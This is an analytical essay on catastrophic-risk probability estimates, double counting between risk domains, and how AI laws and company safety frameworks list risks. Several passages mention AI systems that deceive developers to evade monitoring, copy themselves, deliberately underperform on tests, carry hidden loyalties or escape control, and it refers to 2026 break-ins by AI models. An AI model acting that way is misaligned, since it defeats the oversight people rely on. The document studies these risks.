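Even the misaligned system could meet resistance at several points. A researcher from the think tank RAND writes in Scientific American that to wipe out humanity, an AI system would need, among other things, to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of key physical systems and be able to persuade people. Developers can work on the objective, but laboratories and armed forces have to guard the physical systems.

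Sorting risks by outcome makes it least clear who is responsible for preventing them. No agency is in charge of preventing unrecoverable collapse, although governments could store food or put legal limits on their leaders.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues expect that blaming people more for creating or hiding a catastrophic risk would prevent some catastrophes, but they warn that fear of blame also motivates people to hide risks. For example, a company whose AI system had developed a dangerous goal might prefer to describe the incident as misuse by a customer, and it might be the only one with the records.

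It makes sense to classify a mixed case by its initiator when assigning blame, by its means when planning an emergency response, and by the point of intervention when spending money on prevention. Someone estimating probabilities can use any of these rules, but has to use the same one throughout.

### Counting one catastrophe twice

Imagine 100 equally likely futures. In 10 of them there is an AI catastrophe and in 4 a biological one, but 3 futures appear in both groups, because in those a misaligned AI system uses a pathogen. The number of futures with a catastrophe is 10 + 4 − 3 = 11, not 14. In general,

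P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

A forecaster who sorts by initiator would report a 10% risk from AI and a 1% risk from biology. One who sorts by means would report 7% and 4%. Both get a total of 11%, even though the second puts biological risk four times as high as the first. Adding the larger figure for each domain would give 14%.

The overlap can be a large part of a domain. In a comment on *Nuclear weapons problem profile*, a reader guesses, with low confidence, that AI-linked risks account for most of the risk of nuclear war over the next 30 years or so. If that is right, sorting risks by what initiates them would move more than half of nuclear risk into other domains without reducing the actual danger.

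Simply adding up the estimates in a 2026 survey would give an impossible total of more than 100%. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports the highest probabilities of catastrophe that experts gave for AI risks: 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, 21% for cyberattacks and weapons, 18% for centralised power and unfairly shared benefits, 16.6% for competition between developers, and 12.8% for false information. AInauten, in an article with the same title, adds that researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about 24 risks in the years 2025 to 2030. The experts gave 18 of these risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, so those 18 alone would add up to at least 180%.

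The top five figures add up to about 90%, and all 18 add up to at least 180%, although a total probability can't exceed 100%. The categories clearly overlap. "Dangerous capabilities" includes developing weapons and attacking computers, which are also the subject of the second category, and competition causes harm by producing faulty systems that then cause one of the other catastrophes. The chance of at least one of the five catastrophes would be about 63% if the risks were independent, and 21.5% if the smaller ones occurred only when the largest one did. The published figures don't show which is closer to the truth.

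### Ord's estimates from 2020

Ord's 2020 book contains the best-known set of estimates covering many domains. Aird (2020) put most of them into a public database of such estimates. Each figure is Ord's probability that a cause will lead to an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. The last column shows roughly which of the eight domains each cause would fall under.

| Cause | Ord's estimate | Domain |
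|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | misaligned AI, perhaps with other AI risks |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | biological |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 | unknown threats |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 | partly authoritarian lock-in |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | nuclear |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | none |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | none |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | biological |
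| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | none |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | none |
| Total | 1 in 6 | |

According to *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, "other human-made risks" include dystopias, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments. Ord's table has no separate rows for cyber risk or damage to shared knowledge. Concentration of power through AI might fall under "unaligned AI", dystopias or both, since Ord didn't define "unaligned" precisely.

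The rows add up to about 19%, although 1 in 6 is only 16.7%. Part of the gap disappears if the risks are independent. The chance of surviving all of them is then the product of the chances of surviving each, a formula that Elga et al. (2025) also use in an experiment on how people divide a budget between disasters. Leaving out the tiny natural risks,

1 − (0.9 × 0.967 × 0.967 × 0.98 × 0.999<sup>3</sup>) ≈ 0.18

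The 17.8% figure is lower than the sum because the sum counts a century with two catastrophes twice. It is about 1 in 5.6, so rounding could explain the remaining difference from 1 in 6. Overlap could lower the total further if the same conditions, such as bad government, made several catastrophes likely at once.

However the risks overlap, Ord's total must be between the largest row (10%) and the sum of the rows (19%). An error in a single row can change the total more. Ord writes that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. If the true risk from AI were a third of Ord's figure, the total under independence would be about 12%, and if it were three times that figure, the total would be about 36%. Aird finds even this threefold margin surprisingly narrow, and suspects that uncertainty about a risk's order of magnitude may remain after years of research.

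### When a risk factor matters more than a direct cause

A domain's figure in such a table can greatly understate its importance. Ord gives climate change a 0.1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe directly. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he imagined a century in which climate change "wasn't an issue". International tensions would be lower, and people who now work on the climate could work on other threats. Ord guessed that this would lower total existential risk by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points.

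A hazard's indirect effect can be larger than its direct risk because it can raise all the other risks. Suppose climate change makes every other risk 3% more likely. About 0.5 percentage points of the nearly 17% total risk from those other causes would then be due to climate change, which is five times its direct risk. Similarly, Ord's guess that great-power war accounts for a tenth of all existential risk implies about 1.7 percentage points, compared with 0.1 for nuclear war as a direct cause.

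To measure a risk factor, a forecaster estimates the total risk with and without it and takes the difference. Adding these differences as new rows would double-count them, because they are already part of the rows for AI, pandemics and so on. The differences for several factors can also add up to more than the total risk. In the example of 100 futures, preventing all AI catastrophes might save 10 futures and preventing all biological ones might save 4, which makes 14, although only 11 were in danger. The 3 shared futures count twice because success in either domain could save them.

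Biological defences would be less beneficial if the misaligned system chose another weapon. Better vaccines might then prevent the catastrophe only in the one future where it was purely biological. A forecaster therefore has to predict what an attacker would do after the first plan failed, which the means rule doesn't cover.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Ord's figures are one person's judgement, whereas the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the largest forecasting tournament on the subject, collected forecasts from 169 people. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022, and Hadshar describes its design in a post written with the institute. The participants were experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, mainly about politics and economics over short periods. They made individual forecasts, then discussed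 them in teams, wrote down their reasons and revised their answers. The organisers paid prizes for good explanations.

The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward correct forecasts, so they used "reciprocal scoring" for the distant questions. Participants also predicted what other experts and superforecasters would answer, and scored higher the closer their predictions were to those answers.

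The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. A mixed case could still count in more than one category. The question about nuclear weapons used a "but-for" test, counting deaths that would have been extremely unlikely without such weapons, including deaths from nuclear winter. Deaths in the war caused by the false alarm would therefore count, even though AI agents set it off. Under a similar test for AI, the same deaths would count again. The organisers asked about the total separately instead of adding up the categories.

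These are the superforecasters' median forecasts for 2100. The pathogen figures come from a survey after the tournament, because the funders worried that discussing the subject could spread dangerous information.

| Cause | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% |
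| Causes not due to people | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| Total | 9.05% | 1% |

Experts gave higher estimates. The AI experts' median estimates were 12% for a catastrophe caused by AI and 3% for extinction caused by AI. For all causes together, the median expert gave 20% for catastrophe and 6% for extinction, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

The superforecasters considered nuclear weapons the most likely cause of a catastrophe but AI the most likely cause of extinction, so the ranking of domains depends on the outcome. Ord's figure for AI is 100 times his figure for nuclear war, while the superforecasters' figure for AI is about 5 times their figure for nuclear war. Hadshar's claim that they roughly agree on the ratios between AI, nuclear and natural risks therefore isn't quite right. Ord also puts the risk from engineered pandemics far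 above that from nuclear war, while the superforecasters put it far below. Ord's estimates include collapse and dystopia and run to 2120, which may explain part of the difference.

The superforecasters' extinction figures for separate causes add up to 0.47%, less than half of their total. Overlap can't explain this, because it would make the sum too high. Some of the difference may come from causes the organisers didn't list. The figures are also medians, and medians for separate causes need not add up to the median total. If one person gives AI 10% and nuclear war 0%, a second does the reverse, and a third gives both 0%, the median for each cause is 0%, but the median total is 10%.

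Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after months of argument neither group had materially changed the other's views, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. People who gave a high risk for AI also tended to give high risks for pathogens and nuclear weapons. This may mean that general attitudes to danger influence estimates in every domain, and that a forecaster's errors in different domains don't cancel out.

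### Newer forecasts

By 2025, the organisers knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Both groups were also too optimistic about climate technology. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and forecasters' accuracy was not clearly related to their views on long-term risk.

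The results therefore don't show which group is right about extinction, but they make the 2022 figures for AI look out of date. Forecasters stopped updating on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters who had put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.225% raised it to 1% when assuming that AI able to replace human labour arrives by 2070, and experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. Many of them might well give higher figures today.

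Later forecasts are hard to compare because their questions differ. On the forecasting site Metaculus, *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024) used the tournament's threshold for extinction. The site's forecast was 2%, between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3%. The forecast on a related question was a 27% chance that a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will be due to a failure of AI.

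In 2022, the tournament's AI experts gave a 0.35% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030. The highest figure in the 2026 survey of 272 experts is about 60 times that. Much of the apparent increase could come from the definition of catastrophe, because the tournament's threshold was around 800 million deaths, while AInauten describes the new survey's as millions. Rapid progress in AI probably also explains some of the increase.

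The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the institute's follow-up, which brought together 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned. It used a broader definition of existential catastrophe, which included severe population decline and very low well-being as well as extinction. An organiser who posts as Jhrosenberg explains that the team wanted to stay closer to Ord's definition but struggled to find a satisfactory test for "unrecoverable dystopia". To apply such a test, a judge would have to know that a regime could never fall. This is probably one reason why there are forecasts for pathogens and nuclear weapons but hardly any for authoritarian lock-in.

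Ord thinks the existential risk from climate change has fallen since his book was published, because emissions are well below the worst path scientists had considered and extreme warming from a given amount of carbon now looks less likely. He thinks nuclear risk has risen. Language models may make it easier for someone to learn how to build and release a pathogen, so part of any increase in biological risk would also be an increase in risk from AI.

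### Are such estimates worth anything?

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues against basing laws on these estimates. It accepts that evidence of an existential risk may arrive too late to help, but points out that governments have to set priorities and spend little time on risks such as alien invasion. A 10% chance of extinction within a few decades would make AI a top priority, so it matters whether there is good reason to believe that figure.

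Past data are little help. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal notes that AI has caused far fewer deaths than terrorism, too few to establish a useful trend. Extending such a trend would probably suggest a tiny risk, but the estimate would apply to today's technology, not the future systems that people fear.

Forecasts made without data can differ widely. Ord puts existential risk from unaligned AI at 10%, while James Fodor, a critic of Ord's book, puts it at 0.05%. Aird notes that Fodor considered only one pathway and left out misuse and competition between powerful AI systems, so he and Ord drew the domain's boundaries differently. Fodor also warned readers not to take his estimate very seriously. Agreement between forecasters would be weaker evidence than it seems, because many have read one another's figures.

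Estimates also depend on how researchers ask the question. In comments on the tournament's announcement, one reader cited a survey of the public in which people's risk estimates were about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages. An employee of the institute replied that the tournament's participants were probably less sensitive to this, because the experts mostly had settled views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Nobody in the discussion could cite a test of that claim.

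Another reader suspected that the experts were not typical of their fields. About half of them dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters, and people willing to spend months discussing existential risk may already take it more seriously than their colleagues do. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of superforecasters, and that movement has long treated existential risk as a priority.

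Ranking threats creates a further bias, called the optimizer's curse. Suppose ten threats all have a true probability of 1 in 1,000, and a forecaster is equally likely to estimate each one ten times too high or ten times too low. The forecaster will probably put several threats at 1 in 100, all of them overestimates. The threat at the top of a list is therefore likely to be less probable than its estimate, especially if there is little evidence about it. The bias shrinks if the true probabilities of the threats differ by much more than the errors.

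Researchers who run forecasting tournaments accept many of these points. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) says that ordinary tournaments suit the subject badly because feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-term indicators are hard to find. Reciprocal scoring tries to avoid the delay by scoring participants on how well they predict other forecasters' estimates, but it may reward people for knowing their colleagues. The highest-scoring participants gave lower risk estimates, and superforecasters beat experts mainly at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small group who often discuss forecasts with each other.

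Defenders of these numbers often argue that people who refuse to give one still act on a guess. A government that spends nothing on a threat has treated its probability as negligible, while an explicit estimate lets others question the reasoning or find a catastrophe that somebody counted twice. That is a good argument for making estimates, but it doesn't justify dividing a budget in proportion to them. The tournament's superforecasters thought nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, yet they gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000. They may have thought AI safety was already underfunded.

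## Which domains do governments and AI companies list, and why do their lists differ?

When a government or company puts a risk on an official list, somebody usually has to act on it, for example by testing an AI model, reporting an incident or writing an emergency plan. Nearly all the main lists in use in December 2026 include biological weapons or pandemics, and most include cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. None includes authoritarian lock-in, and few include concentration of power through AI.

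### Lists in law

The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 lists the widest range of hazards. Sundaram and Mani quote its examples: severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden and severe climate change, and threats from emerging technologies. They find the selection criteria unclear. In 2024, the think tank RAND published the assessment that the act called for. It covered the same hazards, except that it considered AI instead of emerging technologies in general.

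The act is about disaster planning, so it lists hazards that could affect the country, whatever their cause. AI laws cover harm that a company's product might do, so they leave out asteroids and natural pandemics, which no AI developer can prevent.

#### California and New York

California's law on advanced AI, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier models", which developers train with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to one of two results in a single incident: death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also be doing at least one of these things:

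- giving expert-level help to somebody who is creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The threshold of 50 casualties is far below the 10 million deaths that Bostrom and Cirkovic considered enough for a global catastrophe. The law covers disasters that a court could recognise, most of which would not threaten civilization.

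The wording also excludes large parts of the domains it seems to cover. If a criminal gang uses AI for a cyberattack but directs every step, the attack may fall outside the second item because people are overseeing the model. "Nuclear" refers to helping someone make or release a weapon, so a war between existing nuclear powers counts only if a model contributes in one of the listed ways. The law excludes lawful activity by the federal government and information that people could easily find elsewhere.

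The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same definition. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the first version, which the governor signed in December 2025, set the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 people killed or seriously injured, prohibited companies from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of such harm, and required a yearly independent audit. Amendments in March 2026 lowered the threshold to more than 50 people but removed the prohibition and the audit requirement.

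Both laws rely mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Developers must also report "critical safety incidents", within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Most kinds of reportable incident require an injury, a death or harm on the scale defined above. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, amendments to the bill had narrowed some categories to incidents that actually result in harm. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such deception.

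The 2026 break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models would probably not have met California's definition, based on what the companies made public. Nobody was hurt, and no reported damage came near $1 billion. The companies may therefore not have had to report these warning signs to the state.

#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places special duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice gives them one way to comply. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code specifies four "systemic risks":

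- A model could help to cause CBRN attacks or accidents.
- People could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model (loss of control).
- A model could make large, sophisticated cyberattacks possible.
- Somebody could use a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of important decision-makers (harmful manipulation).

This list is longer than California's mainly because it includes manipulation, but it also covers cyberattacks more broadly. A model that makes it much easier for criminals to attack a power grid would count, even if the criminals supervised every step.

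The code has no minimum number of deaths. A systemic risk has to be specific to the most advanced capabilities, affect the EU market significantly and be able to spread at scale. Harm that is hard or impossible to reverse strengthens the case for treating a risk as systemic. Lock-in would fit these criteria much better than California's, which require casualties or damage from a single incident.

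Providers that sign the code must assess the four specified risks and look for other risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The examples they must consider include damage to democratic processes and "concentration of power". But each provider decides whether such a risk is systemic, so a company may conclude that its model poses no systemic risks beyond the four.

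The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

### Company lists

Anthropic published the first company framework for catastrophic AI risks in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, and that these frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. The companies then had to write new documents to comply with those laws. Because the legal lists are partly based on the companies' own, agreement between them is weak evidence that they cover the right domains.

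*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sees a consensus on three kinds of threat: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, advanced cyberattacks, and advanced autonomous behaviour by AI. Individual companies divide these threats differently.

#### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up the development of better AI). According to The Decoder, OpenAI tracks a capability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI puts areas it understands less well, such as models copying themselves or deliberately doing badly on tests, into a separate group for research.

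Tracking a risk category can lead a company to act before the evidence is conclusive. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments. If OpenAI had not already defined a "critical" level, the same tests might have led only to an internal debate about how worried to be.

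#### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, has four thresholds:

- AI could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons.
- AI could replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new ones, with consequences at least as bad as those of Covid-19.
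- People rely heavily on AI systems that have access to sensitive assets and could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.
- AI could automate or dramatically speed up research in fields such as weapons, energy, robotics and AI itself, quickly enough to threaten international security or upset the balance of power.

The policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, persuasion or nuclear weapons as such, although weapons research comes under the last item. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". This is close to how researchers use the term and far above California's threshold of 50 people. Anthropic addresses the legal definitions in separate documents, so the lack of a cyberattack threshold in this policy doesn't mean that the company ignores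 cyberattacks.

#### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, covers CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. It also has a more exploratory section on misalignment, meant to identify models that can reason well enough to undermine human control.

### How persuasion left one list and joined others

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion along with cybersecurity, CBRN threats and autonomy. The company dropped persuasion in April 2025. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that recent models had already reached "medium" risk in this category. Under the old framework, OpenAI had said it would not release any model above medium risk, according to Fortune (2025). A persuasion rating one level higher could therefore have blocked a release.

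That timing suggests a commercial motive but doesn't prove one. OpenAI changed the risk levels in the same update, so the old limit would have had to change anyway. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* presents the update as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. Fortune reports that some experts praised the clearer categories and the new attention to models that copy themselves or evade safeguards. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that key risk areas were "being downgraded and excluded".

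By contrast, the EU included harmful manipulation in its code in July 2025, and Google DeepMind added it to its framework in September. Google DeepMind was concerned that somebody could use models to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations.

Manipulation returned to OpenAI's documents as a risk category in May 2026. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with laws in California and the EU, covers cyberattacks, CBRN, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It defines three tiers of increasing capability for every domain except manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory". The company argues that monitoring models after release is often a better defence against influence campaigns than testing them beforehand.

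This argument has some merit. Researchers can measure how far a chatbot moves people's opinions, as the experiments described earlier did, but it is hard to decide how large a shift is dangerous, because persuasion has no point comparable to the working weapon that a biological threshold can refer to. The danger also depends on how people use the model, including how often a subject comes up in their conversations, which a test of the model alone can't reveal.

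Monitoring still can't replace testing, because it starts only after the model is released to the public and depends on the company noticing a campaign among a huge number of ordinary conversations. A test repeated on every model would at least show whether persuasive ability was rising. OpenAI set provisional tiers for loss of control, most of which it also calls exploratory, so it could presumably do the same for manipulation.

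### Surveys of AI risks

The International AI Safety Report 2026 is a large survey meant to describe the risks without assigning duties to anyone. An international group of experts wrote it under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It divides risks from general-purpose AI into three groups. Malicious use covers crime with AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions cover unreliable systems and loss of control. Systemic risks cover effects on jobs and on human autonomy. The 2025 edition had a separate section on market concentration, but the 2026 edition does not.

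The MIT AI Risk Repository was built from other people's lists. For the first version, in 2024, Slattery and colleagues searched for published classifications of AI risks, found 43 and extracted 777 risks from them. They recorded whether each risk came from a person or an AI system, whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after release. They also sorted the risks by subject into seven domains:

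- discrimination and toxic content
- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious use
- interaction between people and computers
- social, economic and environmental harm
- failures and limitations of AI systems

Later versions added more sources and now have 24 subdomains, the same ones the 272 experts had to assess in the survey described earlier.

The original 43 sources covered these domains unevenly. About 76% discussed failures of AI systems, but only 44% discussed misinformation. Just 12% discussed the loss of a shared sense of reality, which is the misinformation subdomain closest to epistemic risk. On average, a source covered about a third of the subdomains. These figures reflect what researchers have written about, so we can't use them to rank the dangers. A danger may be rarely discussed because it is unlikely or new, or because it falls between academic fields.

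Chin reviewed many such classifications and found their choice of categories "fairly subjective". The Chinese framework in that review, for example, separates problems inside AI systems from problems in their use, and divides problems in use into cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical risks. The cognitive risks partly overlap with the epistemic domain, which most Western company frameworks leave out or reduce to manipulation.

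### The lists compared

The table compares these lists with the eight domains. "Yes" means a list has a category for a central part of the domain. "Partly" means the list includes only a small part of the domain, mentions it as an example, or leaves it for further research. In the AI lists, biological and nuclear risk include only the dangers that AI adds.

| List | Bio-logical | Nuclear | Cyber | Epistemic | Lock-in | Misaligned AI | Power through AI | Unknown |
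|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US act and RAND | yes | yes | no | no | no | partly | no | no |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | yes | yes | partly | no | no | yes | no | no |
| EU code | yes | yes | yes | partly | no | yes | partly | partly |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | yes | partly | yes | no | no | partly | no | no |
| OpenAI, legal framework | yes | yes | yes | partly | no | yes | no | no |
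| Anthropic | yes | partly | no | no | no | yes | partly | no |
| Google DeepMind | yes | yes | yes | partly | no | yes | no | no |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | yes | no | yes | partly | no | yes | no | no |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | yes | yes | yes | yes | partly | yes | yes | no |

The repository has the widest coverage, partly because it imposes no obligations, so a new category adds only a few pages. A new category in a law creates work for every company the law covers. The repository's subdomains include the centralisation of power and surveillance at scale, which could both contribute to lock-in.

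Lists marked "Yes" for the same domain can also differ greatly. Every list includes biological risk, but the US act covers natural pandemics, SB 53 covers expert-level help with weapons, and Anthropic has separate thresholds for known and new weapons. For misaligned AI, most lists name loss of control as the risk and treat bad goals as one possible source of it. The EU code, for instance, puts misalignment among a model's "propensities", or tendencies, alongside unreliability and bias.

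### Why the same domains are missing

#### Some harms can be tested in a model

OpenAI makes biological risk testable by defining tiers based on what a model can do. A model reaches the second tier if it gives people with basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 would. It reaches the third if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process of making one without human intervention. Testers can set tasks, compare the results with and without the model, and ask specialists to judge them.

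No similar test can show whether a model will lead to a permanent dictatorship. The same model could have that result in one country but not in another, depending on who controls the army, whether courts are independent and how many other groups have equally good AI.

Chin's analysis helps explain the pattern. It describes CBRN misuse as an intentional act by people using a capable model, with a direct path to harm. Chin added gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict to the categories that companies usually test, and these three combine features differently from CBRN misuse. A company can measure a model's contribution to a weapon much more easily than the model's contribution to a slow change involving thousands of companies and governments.

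Ease of testing only partly explains the lists. Several include nuclear weapons in the CBRN category, even though OpenAI says that nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting. OpenAI thinks the difficulty of getting nuclear material and specialised equipment limits the danger, and it gives priority to biological tests. Some parts of power concentration can also be tested. Davidson and colleagues recommended checking models for hidden loyalties, which are a property of the model, and this is much like checking for any other secret goal.

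#### A company is poorly placed to police its own power

To test whether its model could help a small group seize power, a company would have to treat its own leaders as possible attackers. Anthropic comes closest to doing this. Its policy recommends that, once AI can automate much of AI research, developers be able to show that even the insiders with the most access could not use it to cause a catastrophe. The controls would apply to employees "up to and including the company’s CEO".

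But this is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following such recommendations on its own. Its own plan is to keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for concerning behaviour by staff and AI systems. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. Other bodies inside the company receive the assessment and must sometimes approve it, but the policy requires an outside reviewer only in certain circumstances.

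A government also has a conflict of interest in judging this danger, because it may be the group that gains power. California excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. A lawful federal programme of mass surveillance with AI would therefore not count, however much it reduced people's ability to change their government. The exclusion may have been unavoidable, because an American state has little authority over the federal government.

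#### Laws need measurable thresholds

Companies that can be fined under a law need to know in advance what it requires. "More than 50 people" is a much clearer threshold than "a drastic loss of humanity's potential". Courts can count the injured and estimate the value of a destroyed factory, but they would have trouble measuring how much trust a country had lost or proving that a regime could never fall.

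The phrase "single incident" also excludes harm that builds up across many separate events. If AI-generated medical advice shortened the lives of 10,000 people over ten years, in thousands of unrelated conversations, the death toll would be 200 times California's threshold, but no single incident would have caused it. Gradual disempowerment would be excluded for the same reason, though its scale would be far larger.

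New York's law also excludes falls in share prices from property damage. This prevents a minor fault from counting as a catastrophe under the law just because of an ordinary stock market reaction. It also means that an AI system could wipe out trillions of dollars of savings without meeting the financial threshold, if the loss was entirely in share prices.

### The case for short lists and the case against

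Under the EU code, at least 20 business days are appropriate for testing most systemic risks. A single team testing one risk after another would therefore need at least 80 business days for the four specified risks and 480, or nearly two years, for all 24 of the MIT repository's subdomains. Companies can run tests in parallel, but qualified people are scarce, so a company that had to test for every risk might not test for any of them well.

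Short lists are also easier to enforce. If a law named three capabilities and a company tested only two, anyone could see the omission. The company could more easily satisfy a duty to consider every risk to society, by writing a few vague paragraphs. Companies also don't need to be in charge of every domain, because election authorities, competition regulators and courts have long dealt with propaganda and excessive power, and they can investigate the developer as well as the model.

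The case against short lists is that these other institutions may never get the information they need. A competition regulator can look at prices and market shares, but it has no access to an unreleased model. If developers don't have to test for hidden loyalties or report them, the regulator has no obvious way to discover them.

Leaving a domain off a list can also leave employees who report a problem without legal protection. California forbids developers to punish certain employees for disclosing information about catastrophic risks. An engineer who reported that a model secretly favoured the chief executive might not qualify, because it would be hard to connect the problem to 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Other laws might protect the engineer, but this one was written for employees of AI companies. New York removed a similar protection from its RAISE Act.

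When a domain is left off a list, there is also no record of how its risks change. If nobody measures persuasion for five years, researchers who then start can't tell whether AI has suddenly become dangerously persuasive or has been growing more persuasive all along. The omission is hard to correct because people who want to add the domain will lack the evidence that lawmakers ask for. California's law requires a state department to recommend annual updates to the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers it covers, but not to the definition of catastrophic risk.

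The EU's short compulsory list and longer set of examples are a reasonable compromise, because they limit the number of full assessments while requiring companies to look for other risks. Its weakness is that companies do this search themselves, even for risks that involve their own power. For those risks, an outside body would need to choose the questions and have enough access to the models to check the answers.

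## Can a fixed list cover threats that nobody has described yet?

Of the official lists, only the EU code asks companies to look for risks that it doesn't name. Researchers more often deal with unknown threats by adding a catch-all category. In 2002, Bostrom included "something unforeseen" in all four of his classes of existential risk. In 2020, Ord estimated a 1 in 30 chance that unforeseen human-made risks will cause an existential catastrophe within a century, about 33 times his figure for nuclear war.

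A catch-all category makes any list complete by definition. The category is more useful if somebody can estimate how much danger it covers, or do something about that danger.

### Putting a number on the unforeseen

Suppose that in 1930 somebody had listed the ways in which people might destroy humanity over the next hundred years. The list would have missed nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI, because physicists had not yet discovered nuclear fission, nobody knew the structure of DNA, and there were no electronic computers. If people today are even partly as ignorant, current lists probably miss some of the largest risks of the next century.

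Bostrom reasons similarly about physics experiments. Current theories suggest that no particle accelerator could destroy the Earth, but physicists keep discovering strange phenomena. He therefore worries more about accidents that nobody has thought of than about the ones he can describe.

History gives a reason to put the risk from unforeseen threats above zero, but it can't show whether 1 in 30 is a better estimate than 1 in 300. None of the threats that people failed to foresee in 1930 has caused an existential catastrophe. That record is only slightly reassuring, because people can only look back on a history they survived.

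Another approach is to estimate the total risk without listing any causes, and then subtract the known risks. Astronomers have found no sign of other civilizations, and one possible explanation is that most destroy themselves soon after they develop advanced technology. Bostrom concludes that we can infer little from this about humanity's chances, because life or intelligence may hardly ever evolve in the first place. Subtracting the superforecasters' figures for separate causes from their total doesn't give a reliable estimate either, because the gap may come partly from the use of medians.

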